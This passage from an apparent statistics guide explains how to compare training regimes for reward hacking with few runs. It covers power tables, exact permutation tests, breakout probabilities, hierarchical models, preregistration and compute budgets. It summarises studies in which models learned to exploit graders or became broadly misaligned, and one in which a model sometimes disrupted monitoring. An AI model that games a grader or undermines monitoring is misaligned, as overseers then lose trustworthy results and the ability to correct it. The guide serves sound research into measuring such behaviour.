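The first square root differs from the one in the formula for episodes because the cutoff for significance is calculated as if both regimes had the same probability, b̄. This makes almost no difference for rare events with similar rates. For breakout probabilities of 50% and 10%, it raises the required number of runs per arm from 17 to 20.

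MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a table from a British neuroscience unit, gives 21 for this case. Its other entries show how quickly the number grows for smaller differences:

| Breakout probability, compared with 10% | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 201 |
| 30% | 64 |
| 40% | 33 |
| 50% | 21 |
| 70% | 11 |
| 90% | 7 |

These figures are approximations, and Fisher's exact test requires slightly more runs. The test takes the total number of breakouts as given and calculates the probability that chance alone would divide them between the arms at least as unevenly as observed. Summing the binomial probabilities of every significant outcome gives a power of 74% with 20 runs per arm, 79% with 22 and 81% with 23. Comparing 50% against 10% therefore requires 23 runs per arm, or 46 trained models.

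If one regime never breaks out and the other does half the time, 12 runs per arm are enough. With 6 to 24 runs per arm, Fisher's test is significant when one arm has at least five breakouts and the other has none, but not when the counts are four and zero.

Counting breakouts loses little information when nearly every run ends either close to zero or very high, but it loses more when rates vary smoothly. If the rates are normally distributed, counting the runs above and below the middle takes about 57% more runs than comparing the averages, at least for small differences. Researchers should therefore decide which kind of outcome they expect before they choose a sample size.

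### The smallest possible p-value

With three training runs per regime, an exact permutation test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, however large the difference between regimes. Suppose three reinforcement-learning runs all have higher exploit rates than three distillation runs. If the regime made no difference, each of the C(6, 3) = 20 ways to label three of the six models as reinforcement-learning runs would be equally likely. Only one labeling puts the three highest rates in the reinforcement-learning group, and one puts them in the distillation group. The two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, whether the rates are 1% against 0.5% or 90% against zero.

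Some studies pair their runs, for example by using the same seed for one run under each regime. A permutation test that respects the pairing can only swap the two labels within each pair. With k pairs, this gives 2ᵏ possible arrangements, fewer than without pairing, so the smallest possible p-value is higher.

| Runs per arm | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest p-value | Smallest p-value with pairing |
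|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

The Qwen3-4B experiment had three seeds per condition, so no comparison of two monitors could have given an exact p-value below 0.10. The same limit applies even to the comparison between open and closed loopholes, although that result is convincing for other reasons.

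Four runs per arm can produce a significant result only if every run in one arm breaks out and none in the other does. If the breakout probabilities are 50% and 10%, this happens 4% of the time. Five runs per arm raise the power to 12%.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of what language models learn from random rewards, uses the paired version of the test. It notes that equal averages are not enough for this test, which assumes that swapping the two labels in a pair leaves the probabilities of all outcomes unchanged under the hypothesis of no difference. Two regimes with the same average exploit rate but very different spreads can violate this assumption.

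A t-test can give much smaller p-values because it uses the distances between the rates, not just the number of arrangements. Suppose three runs have exploit rates of 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4%, and three others have 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.2%. The exact test gives p = 0.10, but the t-test gives about 0.00003. The t-test's p-value assumes that the runs are independent and that each regime's rates are normally distributed. Under these assumptions, three close values imply that a distant fourth is nearly impossible.

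That inference fails when runs can break out. If each run has a one-in-three chance of breaking out under either regime, then in 2.2% of studies, or one in 46, all three runs of one regime will break out and none of the other's will. A t-test could then give a p-value below one in 10,000, which would greatly overstate the evidence. The test's false positive rate would still be below 5% in this example, because less uneven splits do not reach significance. Researchers can rely on the t-test with few runs if they have other grounds to believe that rates vary smoothly, but the three runs themselves cannot provide those grounds.

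### No breakouts in k runs

Claims that a regime does *not* cause a behavior also depend on the number of runs. The calculation behind the rule of three works for runs as well as episodes. If all k runs stay clean, it gives this upper limit on the breakout probability b, with one-sided 95% confidence:

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

| Runs, all clean | Upper limit on the breakout probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
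| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |

Three clean runs are compatible with a regime in which most runs break out. It takes 29 clean runs to show that the probability of a breakout is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%. The shortcut 3/k is too rough for so few runs, since it gives 100% for three. A two-sided interval has a slightly higher upper limit. For eight runs without a success, *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports 36.9%, compared with 31% from the formula above.

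A 2026 experiment shows how this affects a negative result. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, in varied coding environments with exploitable graders. Unlike Golechha and colleagues in their main experiments, they did not first fine-tune the models on documents that described the cheats. Both models learned to exploit the environments and became more likely to exploit some new ones. But they showed almost no sign of wider misalignment in tests of sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar conduct. The exception was a test of disrupting monitoring, which Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed both before and after training.

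These results appear to come from one main training run per model, so the upper limit on the probability that a run produces wider misalignment is 95% for each model. Treating both models as draws from a single regime would lower the limit to 78%, but they have different starting points, and the researchers had more trouble training Kimi K2.5. Testing the two finished models more thoroughly would not change either figure.

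The experiment's two clean runs are good evidence that exploitation does not nearly always spread into wider misalignment, but they can't show that such spread is rare. If this kind of training made 90% of runs broadly misaligned, two independent runs would both stay clean only 1% of the time. If it did so in a third of runs, both would stay clean 44% of the time. Results on such tests also varied a lot between seeds in Golechha and colleagues' experiments, which is another reason not to rely on one run.

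### Why small studies exaggerate

A small study that finds a significant difference will usually overestimate it. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this a type M (magnitude) error. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is a harmless 1.12 at 80% power but rises quickly below 50%. They also define a type S (sign) error, a significant estimate with the wrong sign.

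The following figures are for a t-test when the standard deviation between runs equals the true difference:

| Runs per arm | Power | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 29% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 56% | 1.3 |
| 17 | 81% | 1.1 |

Selecting only significant results can inflate the estimated difference. Suppose the true difference and the standard deviation between runs are both 2 points. With three runs per arm and an estimated standard deviation of 2, a measured difference must exceed 4.5 points to be significant. A study can therefore detect the effect only if it overestimates the difference, underestimates the spread, or both. The significant results average 3.9 points. Only about 1% of them have the wrong sign, so in this case the direction is much more reliable than the size.

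Gelman and Carlin's main example has far less power. In a survey of 2,972 people, the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a girl, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Other research suggests that real differences in sex ratios are well under 1 point. Even if the difference were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would exaggerate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reports similar calculations for comparisons of language-processing systems and finds that underpowered comparisons are likely to exaggerate differences severely.

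Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that the type S error is conceptually incoherent and that researchers can learn about inflated effects more simply from the smallest difference that would be significant (4.5 points in the example above). Gelman replied that type S and M calculations are valid under their assumptions and that he still recommends them for planning studies. Both accept that selecting significant results from small studies inflates the estimates.

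The exaggeration affects later studies if researchers use a published difference to plan a replication. Suppose a three-run study reports a difference of 4 points when the true difference is 2, and the next team correctly assumes a standard deviation of 2 points. The team would plan six runs per arm instead of 17. The replication would then have about a 35% chance of detecting the real difference, and a failure to detect it would look like evidence that the first study had found nothing. Gelman and Carlin therefore advise taking the assumed effect from evidence outside the study and repeating the calculation for a range of plausible effect sizes.

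## Which analysis suits many episodes from a few training runs?

The same data can look like overwhelming evidence or almost none, depending on the analysis. Suppose researchers train four models with reinforcement learning and four by distillation, and collect 1,000 episodes from each. They find these numbers of exploits:

| Arm | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
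| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 6 | 5 | 310 | 8.1% |
| Distillation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.35% |

The dataset is invented, but real results can look like this. One experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained a model 16 times on math problems with random rewards. Accuracy started at 13.5%, and the best run reached 80.0%. The average gain across all 16 runs was 4.5 points, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average.

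### Four p-values from one dataset

| Analysis | p-value | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Test on all 8,000 episodes, pooled by arm | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | These eight models |
| Welch's t-test on the eight run rates | 0.38 | The regimes' average rates |
| Exact rank test on the eight run rates | 0.14 | Whether one regime's runs tend to rank higher |
| Fisher's test on breakouts | 1.0 | The regimes' breakout probabilities |

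The pooled test compares 325 exploits in 4,000 episodes with 14 in 4,000. If the researchers collected new episodes from these eight models, the reinforcement-learning models would again exploit more on average, as the test indicates. But nearly all of the difference comes from one model, and the test cannot account for how often training produces such a model.

Welch's t-test allows the two arms to have different spreads. It divides the difference between the average run rates by its standard error, √(s₁²/k + s₂²/k), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the run rates in the two arms. Here the difference is 7.8 points and the standard error is 7.6, so t = 1.02 and p = 0.38. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −16 to 32 points.

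A more extreme breakout would not make the difference significant. If the fourth run had 900 exploits instead of 310, the difference would be 22.5 points and the standard error 22.4. When one of a regime's k runs reaches a rate h and all the other runs stay near l, both the difference and its standard error are close to (h − l)/k, so t stays near 1. This low t is reasonable because one breakout in eight runs is little evidence about which regime produces breakouts more often.

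The rank test uses only the order of the eight counts, so 310 has the same effect as 7 would. Of the 70 ways to assign the labels, 10 give a split at least this uneven. Much of this weak evidence comes from the other three reinforcement-learning runs, whose counts of 4, 5 and 6 are slightly higher than the distillation counts.

Fisher's test gives p = 1.0 because a single breakout has to fall in one arm or the other. The exact 95% intervals for the breakout probability are 0.6% to 81% for reinforcement learning and 0% to 60% for distillation. The data show that this reinforcement-learning regime can produce a breakout, but not that distillation can't or that it does so less often.

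### Testing the run rates

A safe default is to summarize each independent run by one number and then test those numbers, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends. Medical researchers do the same in cluster randomized trials, where everyone in a clinic or village is assigned the same treatment. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* describes calculating a proportion for each cluster and then comparing the proportions with a test such as the t-test.

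In *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022) simulated trials with 8 to 30 clusters in total. An unweighted t-test on cluster summaries, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus two, kept the false positive rate near 5% in more than 97% of scenarios. With few clusters of equal size, it also had more power than a regression on the individual outcomes. This case is relevant to training runs because researchers can usually collect the same number of episodes from each model. But the simulated outcomes occurred in at least 10% of people in the control arm, and the distribution of cluster effects never had two peaks, so these results may not hold for breakouts.

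Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, argue against averaging first because it discards variation at lower levels and makes overconfident estimates more likely. That can happen when researchers average over the units they want to generalize about. It is less of a problem for run rates because the spread between measured rates already includes the noise from sampling episodes, though this analysis does lose information about tasks.

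Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured how often common tests find a difference where none exists. They drew samples from normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and from 192 real runs of each of two robot-control algorithms. They shifted the distributions so that both had the same center, then applied each test at the 5% level:

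| Test | False positives | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Far too many with 40 seeds or fewer per arm | Avoid below 50 seeds |
| Rank tests | Above 10% at every sample size for two-peaked distributions with unequal spreads | Check the assumptions first |
| t-test and Welch's t-test | About 10% if one distribution is skewed; slightly above 5% for two peaks and fewer than ten seeds | Prefer Welch's, with a 1% cutoff if in doubt |

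Rank tests get worse with more runs when one distribution is skewed and the other is symmetric. A regime with occasional breakouts and one without could differ in this way, so following the usual advice to switch to a rank test when data are not normal can make the analysis worse.

The invented dataset shows why the bootstrap fails. If researchers resample whole runs within each arm, 32% of the draws leave out the breakout entirely. Even in those draws, the reinforcement-learning average is usually slightly higher, because its other counts are 4, 5 and 6. The 95% interval for the difference, about 0.05 to 23 points, therefore excludes zero. Four runs per arm are too few to support the conclusion that the arms differ, because resampling can draw only the four counts observed in each arm, and the regime could produce others.

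Colas and colleagues also advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten seeds, but this probably reflects their version of the test. With three seeds per arm, their test detected a small difference 12% of the time at the 5% level. An exact test with three seeds per arm can never reach that level, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.10. Their version used random relabelings and probably did not count the observed labeling as one of the possibilities. An exact test keeps false positives at or below 5% for any number of runs, as long as the two regimes have the same distribution when there is no effect.

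### Averaging over seeds does not make them the sample

A test can use data from several seeds and still ignore the variation between them. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the researchers evaluated each model ten times on each test problem. For each problem, they averaged the 30 scores from a condition's three seeds, then compared the conditions with a paired t-test across the 113 problems. Because the unit of analysis is the problem, the test measures whether these particular models would also differ on new problems of the same kind.

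This matters a lot for the monitored condition in which one of three runs reached an exploit rate of about 45%. If that run's model exploits every problem at the same rate, the condition's average for each problem is about 15%, and a paired test against the runs trained without the loophole gives t ≈ 30. Welch's t-test on the three runs in each arm gives t = 1 and p = 0.42.

The paired test does take account of which problems the researchers chose, which a t-test on run rates leaves out if every model faces the same problems. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors with three training seeds per condition, includes both sources of error. In the notation used here, its standard error for a difference between two conditions is

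SE = √(V + s₁²/k + s₂²/k).

V is the variance of the difference between the two conditions when researchers resample the test cases, using the same draw for both. The study adjusts the degrees of freedom for the small number of seeds. For exploit rates, researchers would resample tasks.

### Models with a level for runs

Hierarchical models account for variation among episodes and among runs in a single analysis. They can handle unequal numbers of episodes and differences between tasks, and they can incorporate information from earlier studies, but the analyst has to assume a distribution for the rates across runs.

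The beta-binomial model assumes that each run's true rate pᵢ comes from a beta distribution and that its count xᵢ then follows a binomial distribution:

pᵢ ~ Beta(a, b), xᵢ ~ Binomial(m, pᵢ).

The regime's average rate is μ = a/(a + b), and the intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). Researchers estimate a and b by finding the values that make the observed counts most probable. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar model for accuracy across tasks.

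For the four reinforcement-learning runs, this gives an average of about 8% and an intraclass correlation of 0.19. The fitted curve falls steadily from zero and implies that about half of all runs have rates between 1% and 20%, but none of the four runs had a rate in that range. If the model were correct, this would happen about 5% of the time, so four runs are too few to reject it firmly.

Comparisons of two arms often assume that both share one value of ρ. In the invented dataset, this assumption gives estimated averages of 5.6% for the reinforcement-learning arm and 3.5% for the distillation arm, and the latter is ten times the measured rate. Because the reinforcement-learning runs vary so much, the shared ρ is large, and the four low distillation rates could be due to chance. The test for a difference between the arms gives p ≈ 0.5. Roberts, Roberts and Batistatou (2013), in *The implications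 of differential clustering for analysis of binary outcomes*, point out that clustering can differ between the arms of a trial. Separate values of ρ would avoid the problem here, but each would depend on only four runs.

Logistic regression with random effects puts the variation on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. For run i and task t,

logit(pᵢₜ) = β₀ + β₁gᵢ + uᵢ + vₜ,

where gᵢ is 1 for reinforcement learning and 0 for distillation. The run effects uᵢ and task effects vₜ come from normal distributions with mean zero, and the data determine their variances. In this simple form, a regime raises the odds of an exploit by the same factor on every task. If some regimes exploit only certain tasks, the model needs extra terms for that. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, include such interactions between models, tasks and scaffolds (the software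 that lets a model use tools). They found that even an unlimited number of tasks would add at most about 0.10 to the reliability of model rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the benchmarks covered so few scaffolds. Extra tasks cannot make up for a shortage of training runs either.

The coefficient β₁ compares typical runs, not average rates. In a rough fit to the invented dataset, the run effects have a standard deviation of about 1.5. The fitted exploit rate is 1.6% for a typical reinforcement-learning run but averages 4.0% over all such runs, because a few runs have high rates. Both figures are below the measured average of 8.1%.

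*A comparison of observation-level random effect and Beta-Binomial models for modelling overdispersion* (Harrison, 2015) tested both kinds of model on simulated ecological data. A model with normal effects on the log-odds scale gave biased estimates when the data came from a beta-binomial process, and the beta-binomial model tended to underestimate effects in the reverse case. Harrison suggests fitting both and treating a disagreement as a warning. That warning would apply to the invented dataset, where the beta-binomial fit with a shared ρ gives an odds ratio of 1.7 and comparing average log odds gives 4.3.

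### Few runs and zero counts

With fewer than five groups, both of Harrison's models performed poorly, especially in estimating the variance between groups, and a larger total sample did not seem to help. *Fixed or random?* (Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, 2022) describes a common symptom, in which the estimated variance between groups is exactly zero. The model then treats all episodes in an arm as independent and gives the same p-value as pooling them. If three runs per arm have a true design effect of 2, meaning that variation between runs doubles the variance of the average, the estimate would still be zero by chance about a quarter of the time.

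Oberpriller and colleagues recommend switching to a separate fixed effect for each group when this happens. They simulated the effect of temperature on plants, with mountains as the groups, and temperature varied within each mountain. A training regime does not vary within a run, so a separate effect for each run would absorb the whole difference between regimes. Comparing regimes therefore needs another remedy, such as a t-test on each run's rate of the behavior.

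To correct mixed models for small samples, Thompson and colleagues recommend a restricted estimation method and a t distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of clusters minus two. Researchers often omit such corrections, or at least do not report them. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* reviewed 100 trials, and none of the 67 that used mixed models or a related method reported a correction.

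Zero counts cause a different problem. If all four distillation runs had shown no exploits, the best-fitting log odds for that arm would be minus infinity, and β₁ would be infinite. Thompson and colleagues avoid undefined values in their cluster-level analysis by adding half an event and half a non-event to every cluster. This works reasonably well for common outcomes but not for rare ones. A run of 1,000 episodes with no exploits is given the log odds of a 0.05% rate, while a run of 10,000 with no exploits is given the log odds of a 0.005% rate. Even if the models behave identically, the estimated odds ratio then depends on the number of episodes in each run, a problem that differences in rates do not have.

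A Bayesian version puts prior distributions on β₀, β₁ and the variances, for example a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1.5 on β₁. This gives a distribution over plausible values that stays finite even with zero counts. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a hierarchical prior to keep its variance estimates positive for tasks that a model has always failed. However, the prior matters a lot when there are few runs. Hardy and colleagues use priors to stabilize estimates near 0% and 100%, but warn that priors cannot replace comparisons missing from the data.

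Published tests of hierarchical models are encouraging, but most don't involve comparing a few training runs. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data with Bayesian hierarchical models than with the cluster bootstrap. NIST found that well-specified mixed models gave similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods and measured uncertainty more efficiently, but required more assumptions. Both studies used benchmark results, which typically have many groups because each task is a group. Four training runs per arm provide far less information about the spread between groups.

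### Separating breakouts from ordinary rates

A mixture model suits runs that either stay near zero or break out. In regime g, a run breaks out with probability b_g. Its count then comes from a beta-binomial distribution with a high average rate, h_g. Otherwise it comes from one with a low average rate, l_g:

P(xᵢ) = b_g · BB(xᵢ | h_g, ρ_h) + (1 − b_g) · BB(xᵢ | l_g, ρ_l).

BB stands for the beta-binomial probability, and ρ_h and ρ_l allow for variation within each group of runs.

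In the invented dataset, the groups are so far apart that researchers can do most of this analysis by hand. One of four reinforcement-learning runs broke out, and none of the distillation runs did. The exploit rate was 0.5% (15 of 3,000) in the clean reinforcement-learning runs and 0.35% (14 of 4,000) in the distillation runs, a difference well within sampling noise (p ≈ 0.35). Because only one run broke out, researchers cannot estimate how much the exploit rate after a breakout varies between runs.

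In a Bayesian comparison of the breakout probabilities, the choice of prior heavily affects the estimated size of the difference but hardly changes the chance that reinforcement learning has the higher probability. If every probability from 0% to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, that chance is 78%, and the estimated breakout probabilities are 33% and 17%. With a Beta(1, 9) prior, which has an average of 10%, the chance is 76%, but the estimates fall to 14% and 7%.

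A mixture model cannot detect a second peak if a small study happens to contain no breakouts. A run that stops partway through a breakout may also fit neither of the model's groups. With so few runs, researchers can more easily defend a breakout threshold chosen in advance than one estimated by the model.

### Borrowing the spread from other conditions

When some conditions have only one run, researchers can estimate the variation between seeds from conditions with several runs. Nadaf (2026) did this in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, which studies how training on narrow bad advice makes a model misbehave more broadly. One experiment kept the amount of bad training data fixed and spread it over one to four domains, such as medical advice and insecure code. Nadaf measured how much training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers, in nats.

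The model trained on all four domains had an average rise of 128.2 nats across three seeds. Training on a matched mixture of harmless data gave a rise of 115.2 nats with two seeds. Nadaf also added together the weight changes from four single-domain models, with one seed each, and the merged model had a rise of 115.6 nats. Resampling the test prompts would treat all these models as fixed, so Nadaf pooled the variance between seeds over every condition that had more than one. The resulting standard deviation was 0.21 nats. Nadaf also used it for the single-seed conditions, assuming their results would vary just as much if the models were retrained.

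That assumption looks safe for this measure. The difference between harmful and harmless mixtures was 13.0 nats, with an interval from 8.5 to 17.5, and almost all of the uncertainty came from the prompts. Even if the true standard deviation between seeds were ten times the pooled estimate, the difference would still be clearly above zero.

Pooling variance estimates across conditions is defensible when the conditions involve similar training, the conditions with several seeds have similar spreads, and the measure varies smoothly. Pooling can make small studies much more precise, because three runs leave only two degrees of freedom for estimating a variance. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of visual counting, repeated its evaluation three times for each of 18 combinations of model and condition. Pooling gave 36 degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 0.70 points, so the study treats gaps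 above 1.93 points as real.

But the individual standard deviations in *DecoyCount* ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 points. The noisiest combination's own standard deviation would give a threshold of about 6.8 points for the difference between two single results. The pooled threshold is therefore too lenient for that combination and too strict for the steadiest one. These standard deviations come from repeated evaluations of existing models, and training runs could differ even more. *$\varepsilon$-SegFormer* (2026), a study of image segmentation, applies a pooled standard deviation to experiments with one training seed, but states that it has not measured whether those experiments vary equally.

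Pooling would be badly wrong in the invented dataset. The four distillation rates have a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points. If researchers had trained only the fourth reinforcement-learning model and used that standard deviation for it, its rate of 31% would be more than 200 standard deviations above the distillation average. Conditions in which no run breaks out provide no information about how often runs break out in another condition.

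### Choosing checkpoints and behaviors in advance

Even a correct test can mislead if researchers choose what to test after seeing the results. Suppose a model's true exploit rate stays at 0.5% throughout training, and researchers measure it at ten checkpoints with 1,000 episodes each. The highest of the ten measured rates will be 0.87% on average. If they report the highest rate for one arm and the final rate for the other, the first arm will tend to look worse even if both have the same true rate. The problem is worse when exploitation rises and falls during training, as it did in the runs from which Golechha and colleagues picked checkpoints by hand.

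The simplest remedy is to fix the checkpoint in advance, such as the last step or a set number of steps. If researchers need to choose a checkpoint by its results, they can apply the same written rule to every run and then measure the chosen model with new episodes. New episodes remove the inflation from sampling noise, though the rule still tends to pick checkpoints where the true rate was high. Researchers can also average over checkpoints. *Probe with Participation Trophies* averages within each seed before it tests the seeds, so a run with more checkpoints does not count as more evidence.

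Researchers may also want to compare whole training curves. Colas and colleagues give an example with 100 evaluation steps, in which they conclude that two algorithms differ if more than 50 steps show a significant difference. With a cutoff of α at each step, chance produces 100α false positives on average. The probability of 50 or more is then at most 100α/50, so a cutoff of 2.5% keeps the overall error below 5%. This holds even though neighboring steps are strongly correlated, provided that the researchers set the number 50 before running any test.

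Testing many behaviors also makes false positives more likely. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests. Holm's method guarantees the same limit but is less strict. It compares the smallest of n p-values with 0.05/n, the next with 0.05/(n − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

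Few studies with a handful of runs have enough power for either correction. With four runs per arm, the smallest possible exact p-value is 0.029, which is above the 0.025 cutoff for two behaviors. With five runs per arm, a behavior can meet the cutoff when up to six are tested, but only if every run in one arm has a higher rate than every run in the other. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model needs no correction because it estimates all the effects together. Such a model can reduce false alarms by pulling extreme estimates toward the average, but only if it includes all the behaviors and makes reasonable assumptions about how much the effects vary across them.

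Corrections for multiple testing need to cover only the tests from which researchers could have chosen a result to report after seeing the data. Nadaf follows this rule and leaves hypotheses fixed before the experiment out of the correction. The experiment with four domains shows why fixing them in advance matters. The jointly trained model scored 12.6 nats higher than the merged one on the main measure, but 9.2 nats lower on a second measure that also counts changes in the probability of aligned answers. Both intervals excluded zero, so a researcher free to choose afterward could have reported either result alone. Nadaf had named the main measure in advance and reported both results. Nadaf had also set 47.3 nats as the smallest difference that would matter, and reported that the main result was well below it.

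A preregistration for a comparison of regimes can be short. *Update on the transfusion in gastrointestinal bleeding (TRIGGER) trial*, a published plan for a trial with only six clusters, specifies an analysis of cluster summaries that weights each cluster equally. For training runs, the plan would include the main behavior, the checkpoint, the test and the breakout threshold. It should also specify how to handle runs that crash or whose reward collapses. If researchers decide this afterward, they could drop the fourth run as a failure, which would leave an apparently clean regime with a rate of 0.5%.

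## What does another training run cost, and how should a budget be split?

A reinforcement-learning run can cost less than a dollar or more than $300,000, depending mostly on the size of the model and the length of the run. An episode can cost from about a tenth of a cent to $50. With both prices and a rough value for the intraclass correlation ρ, researchers can calculate how many episodes to collect from each model before it makes more sense to train another one.

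### Prices from one billion parameters upward

In *PocketRL*, Chung and Du (2026) averaged GPU rental quotes from several cloud providers on November 25, 2026. An hour cost $3.28 on an H100, a common data-center GPU, $1.87 on the older A100, and $0.65 on an RTX 5090, a consumer card. The H100 quotes ranged from $2.27 to $4.89. Software can affect the cost even more. Chung and Du estimated that the same 100 training steps on a 27-billion-parameter model would cost $24 with their own memory-saving program and $103 to $343 with four other programs.

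The cheapest runs come from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The company trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts under rules such as "no commas", and secretly added reward for a planted word such as "silver". A 100-step run took half an hour and cost $0.64. The Qwen3-4B runs took about three hours on four H200 GPUs. Those that also saved the model's internal activations for a probe needed a fifth GPU and cost about $60.

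Agents need more compute to train because they take many steps per attempt. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports about 288 GPU-hours for one run of an 8-billion-parameter agent. The main reinforcement-learning run by Raoof and colleagues used 24 A100s for about 46 hours. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 1,256 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to make a 30-billion-parameter model reason in Cantonese. The largest runs here are from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which studied how results improve as runs get longer and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours across the whole project.

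| Reinforcement-learning run | Computing time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1B model, planted word (Prime Intellect) | half an hour | $0.64 |
| 7B model, math (Chung and Du) | under 8 hours on one RTX 5090 | $4.71 |
| Qwen3-4B, replaceable tests, with probe | 17.5 GPU-hours | $60 |
| 8B agent (*Context-Aware RL*) | 288 GPU-hours | $940 |
| 8B coding agent (Raoof and colleagues) | 1,100 GPU-hours | $2,100 |
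| 30B model, Cantonese (Cheng and colleagues) | 1,256 GPU-hours | $4,100 |
| 8B model, one design test (Khatri and colleagues) | 16,000 GPU-hours | $52,000 |
| 8B model, longest run (Khatri and colleagues) | 100,000 GPU-hours | $330,000 |

The last five costs are based on Chung and Du's prices, using the A100 price for Raoof and colleagues' run and the H100 price for the others. Khatri and colleagues used GB200s, which are newer and usually rent for more, so their runs probably cost more than the table shows.

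Episodes are cheap when a small model gives one short answer. A $60 Qwen3-4B run generated 51,200 attempts, so each cost at most about a tenth of a cent. Long tasks on commercial models cost far more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports costs of $5 to $50 per episode and gives this as the reason for testing each model on only 40 separate task instances and 35 chains of linked tasks. A thousand such episodes would cost $5,000 to $50,000.

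The compute used for a finished run doesn't include failed attempts or tuning. Cheng and colleagues' two released models took 1,697 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, but failed attempts raised the total by 46%, to 2,472. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter open model, the developers tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, which took about 37,000 GPU-hours in all. Researchers tune a regime only once, though, so an additional seed usually takes much less compute than reaching the first successful run.

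### How many episodes to collect from each run

Suppose a run costs C and an episode costs c, so an arm with k runs and m episodes per run costs B = k(C + mc). The arm's average has variance μ(1 − μ)/k · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m], where μ is the regime's average exploit rate. Substituting k = B/(C + mc) gives

μ(1 − μ)/B · (C + mc) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Multiplying out the last two factors gives four terms. Two of them, Cρ and c(1 − ρ), do not depend on m. Of the others, mcρ grows with m and C(1 − ρ)/m shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at

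m = √[(C/c) · (1 − ρ)/ρ].

*Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (Candel and van Breukelen, 2026) derives the same rule for the size of therapy groups in medical trials. The rule does not depend on the total budget B, so a laboratory with more money should train more models and test each one as much as before.

| Price of a run and of an episode | ρ = 0.002 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.4 |
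|---|---|---|---|
| $60 and 1 cent | 1,730 episodes | 540 | 95 |
| $60 and $5 | 77 | 24 | 4 |
| $100,000 and $5 | 3,160 | 990 | 170 |

The value 0.4 comes from the earlier example in which a third of runs reach a 50% exploit rate. When runs differ that much, a few episodes are enough to tell them apart, so nearly all the budget should go to training.

If a run costs $60 and an episode costs $5, the rule gives 24 episodes per run at ρ = 0.02. At an average exploit rate of 2%, most models would show no exploits in 24 episodes. That is fine for estimating the regime's average, but the data would provide almost no information about any single model. Researchers who also want to know which runs are safe need more episodes per run than the rule gives.

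Small departures from the optimum make little difference. With $60 runs, one-cent episodes and ρ = 0.02, using anywhere from 270 to 1,080 episodes per run raises the variance by less than 4%. Using 100 raises it by 27%, and using 10,000 more than doubles it. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives a similar medical example, where each subject costs 60 and each measurement costs 10. The formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per subject. The study would cost 8,640 with three measurements per subject, 8,400 with four and 8,580 with five, but 12,180 with one.

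Researchers rarely know ρ in advance. Candel and van Breukelen recommend choosing a plausible range and planning for its largest value, where the variance is highest. The study then has at least the intended power anywhere in the range. They also warn that if the largest value is unlikely, planning for it can make a study much more expensive than necessary.

### Two complete budgets

The earlier example compared regimes with average exploit rates of 2% and 4%, each with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. With $60 runs and one-cent episodes, 80% power costs:

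| Episodes per run | Runs per arm | Total for both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | $3,416 |
| 540 | 19 | $2,485 |
| 1,000 | 18 | $2,520 |
| 10,000 | 17 | $5,440 |

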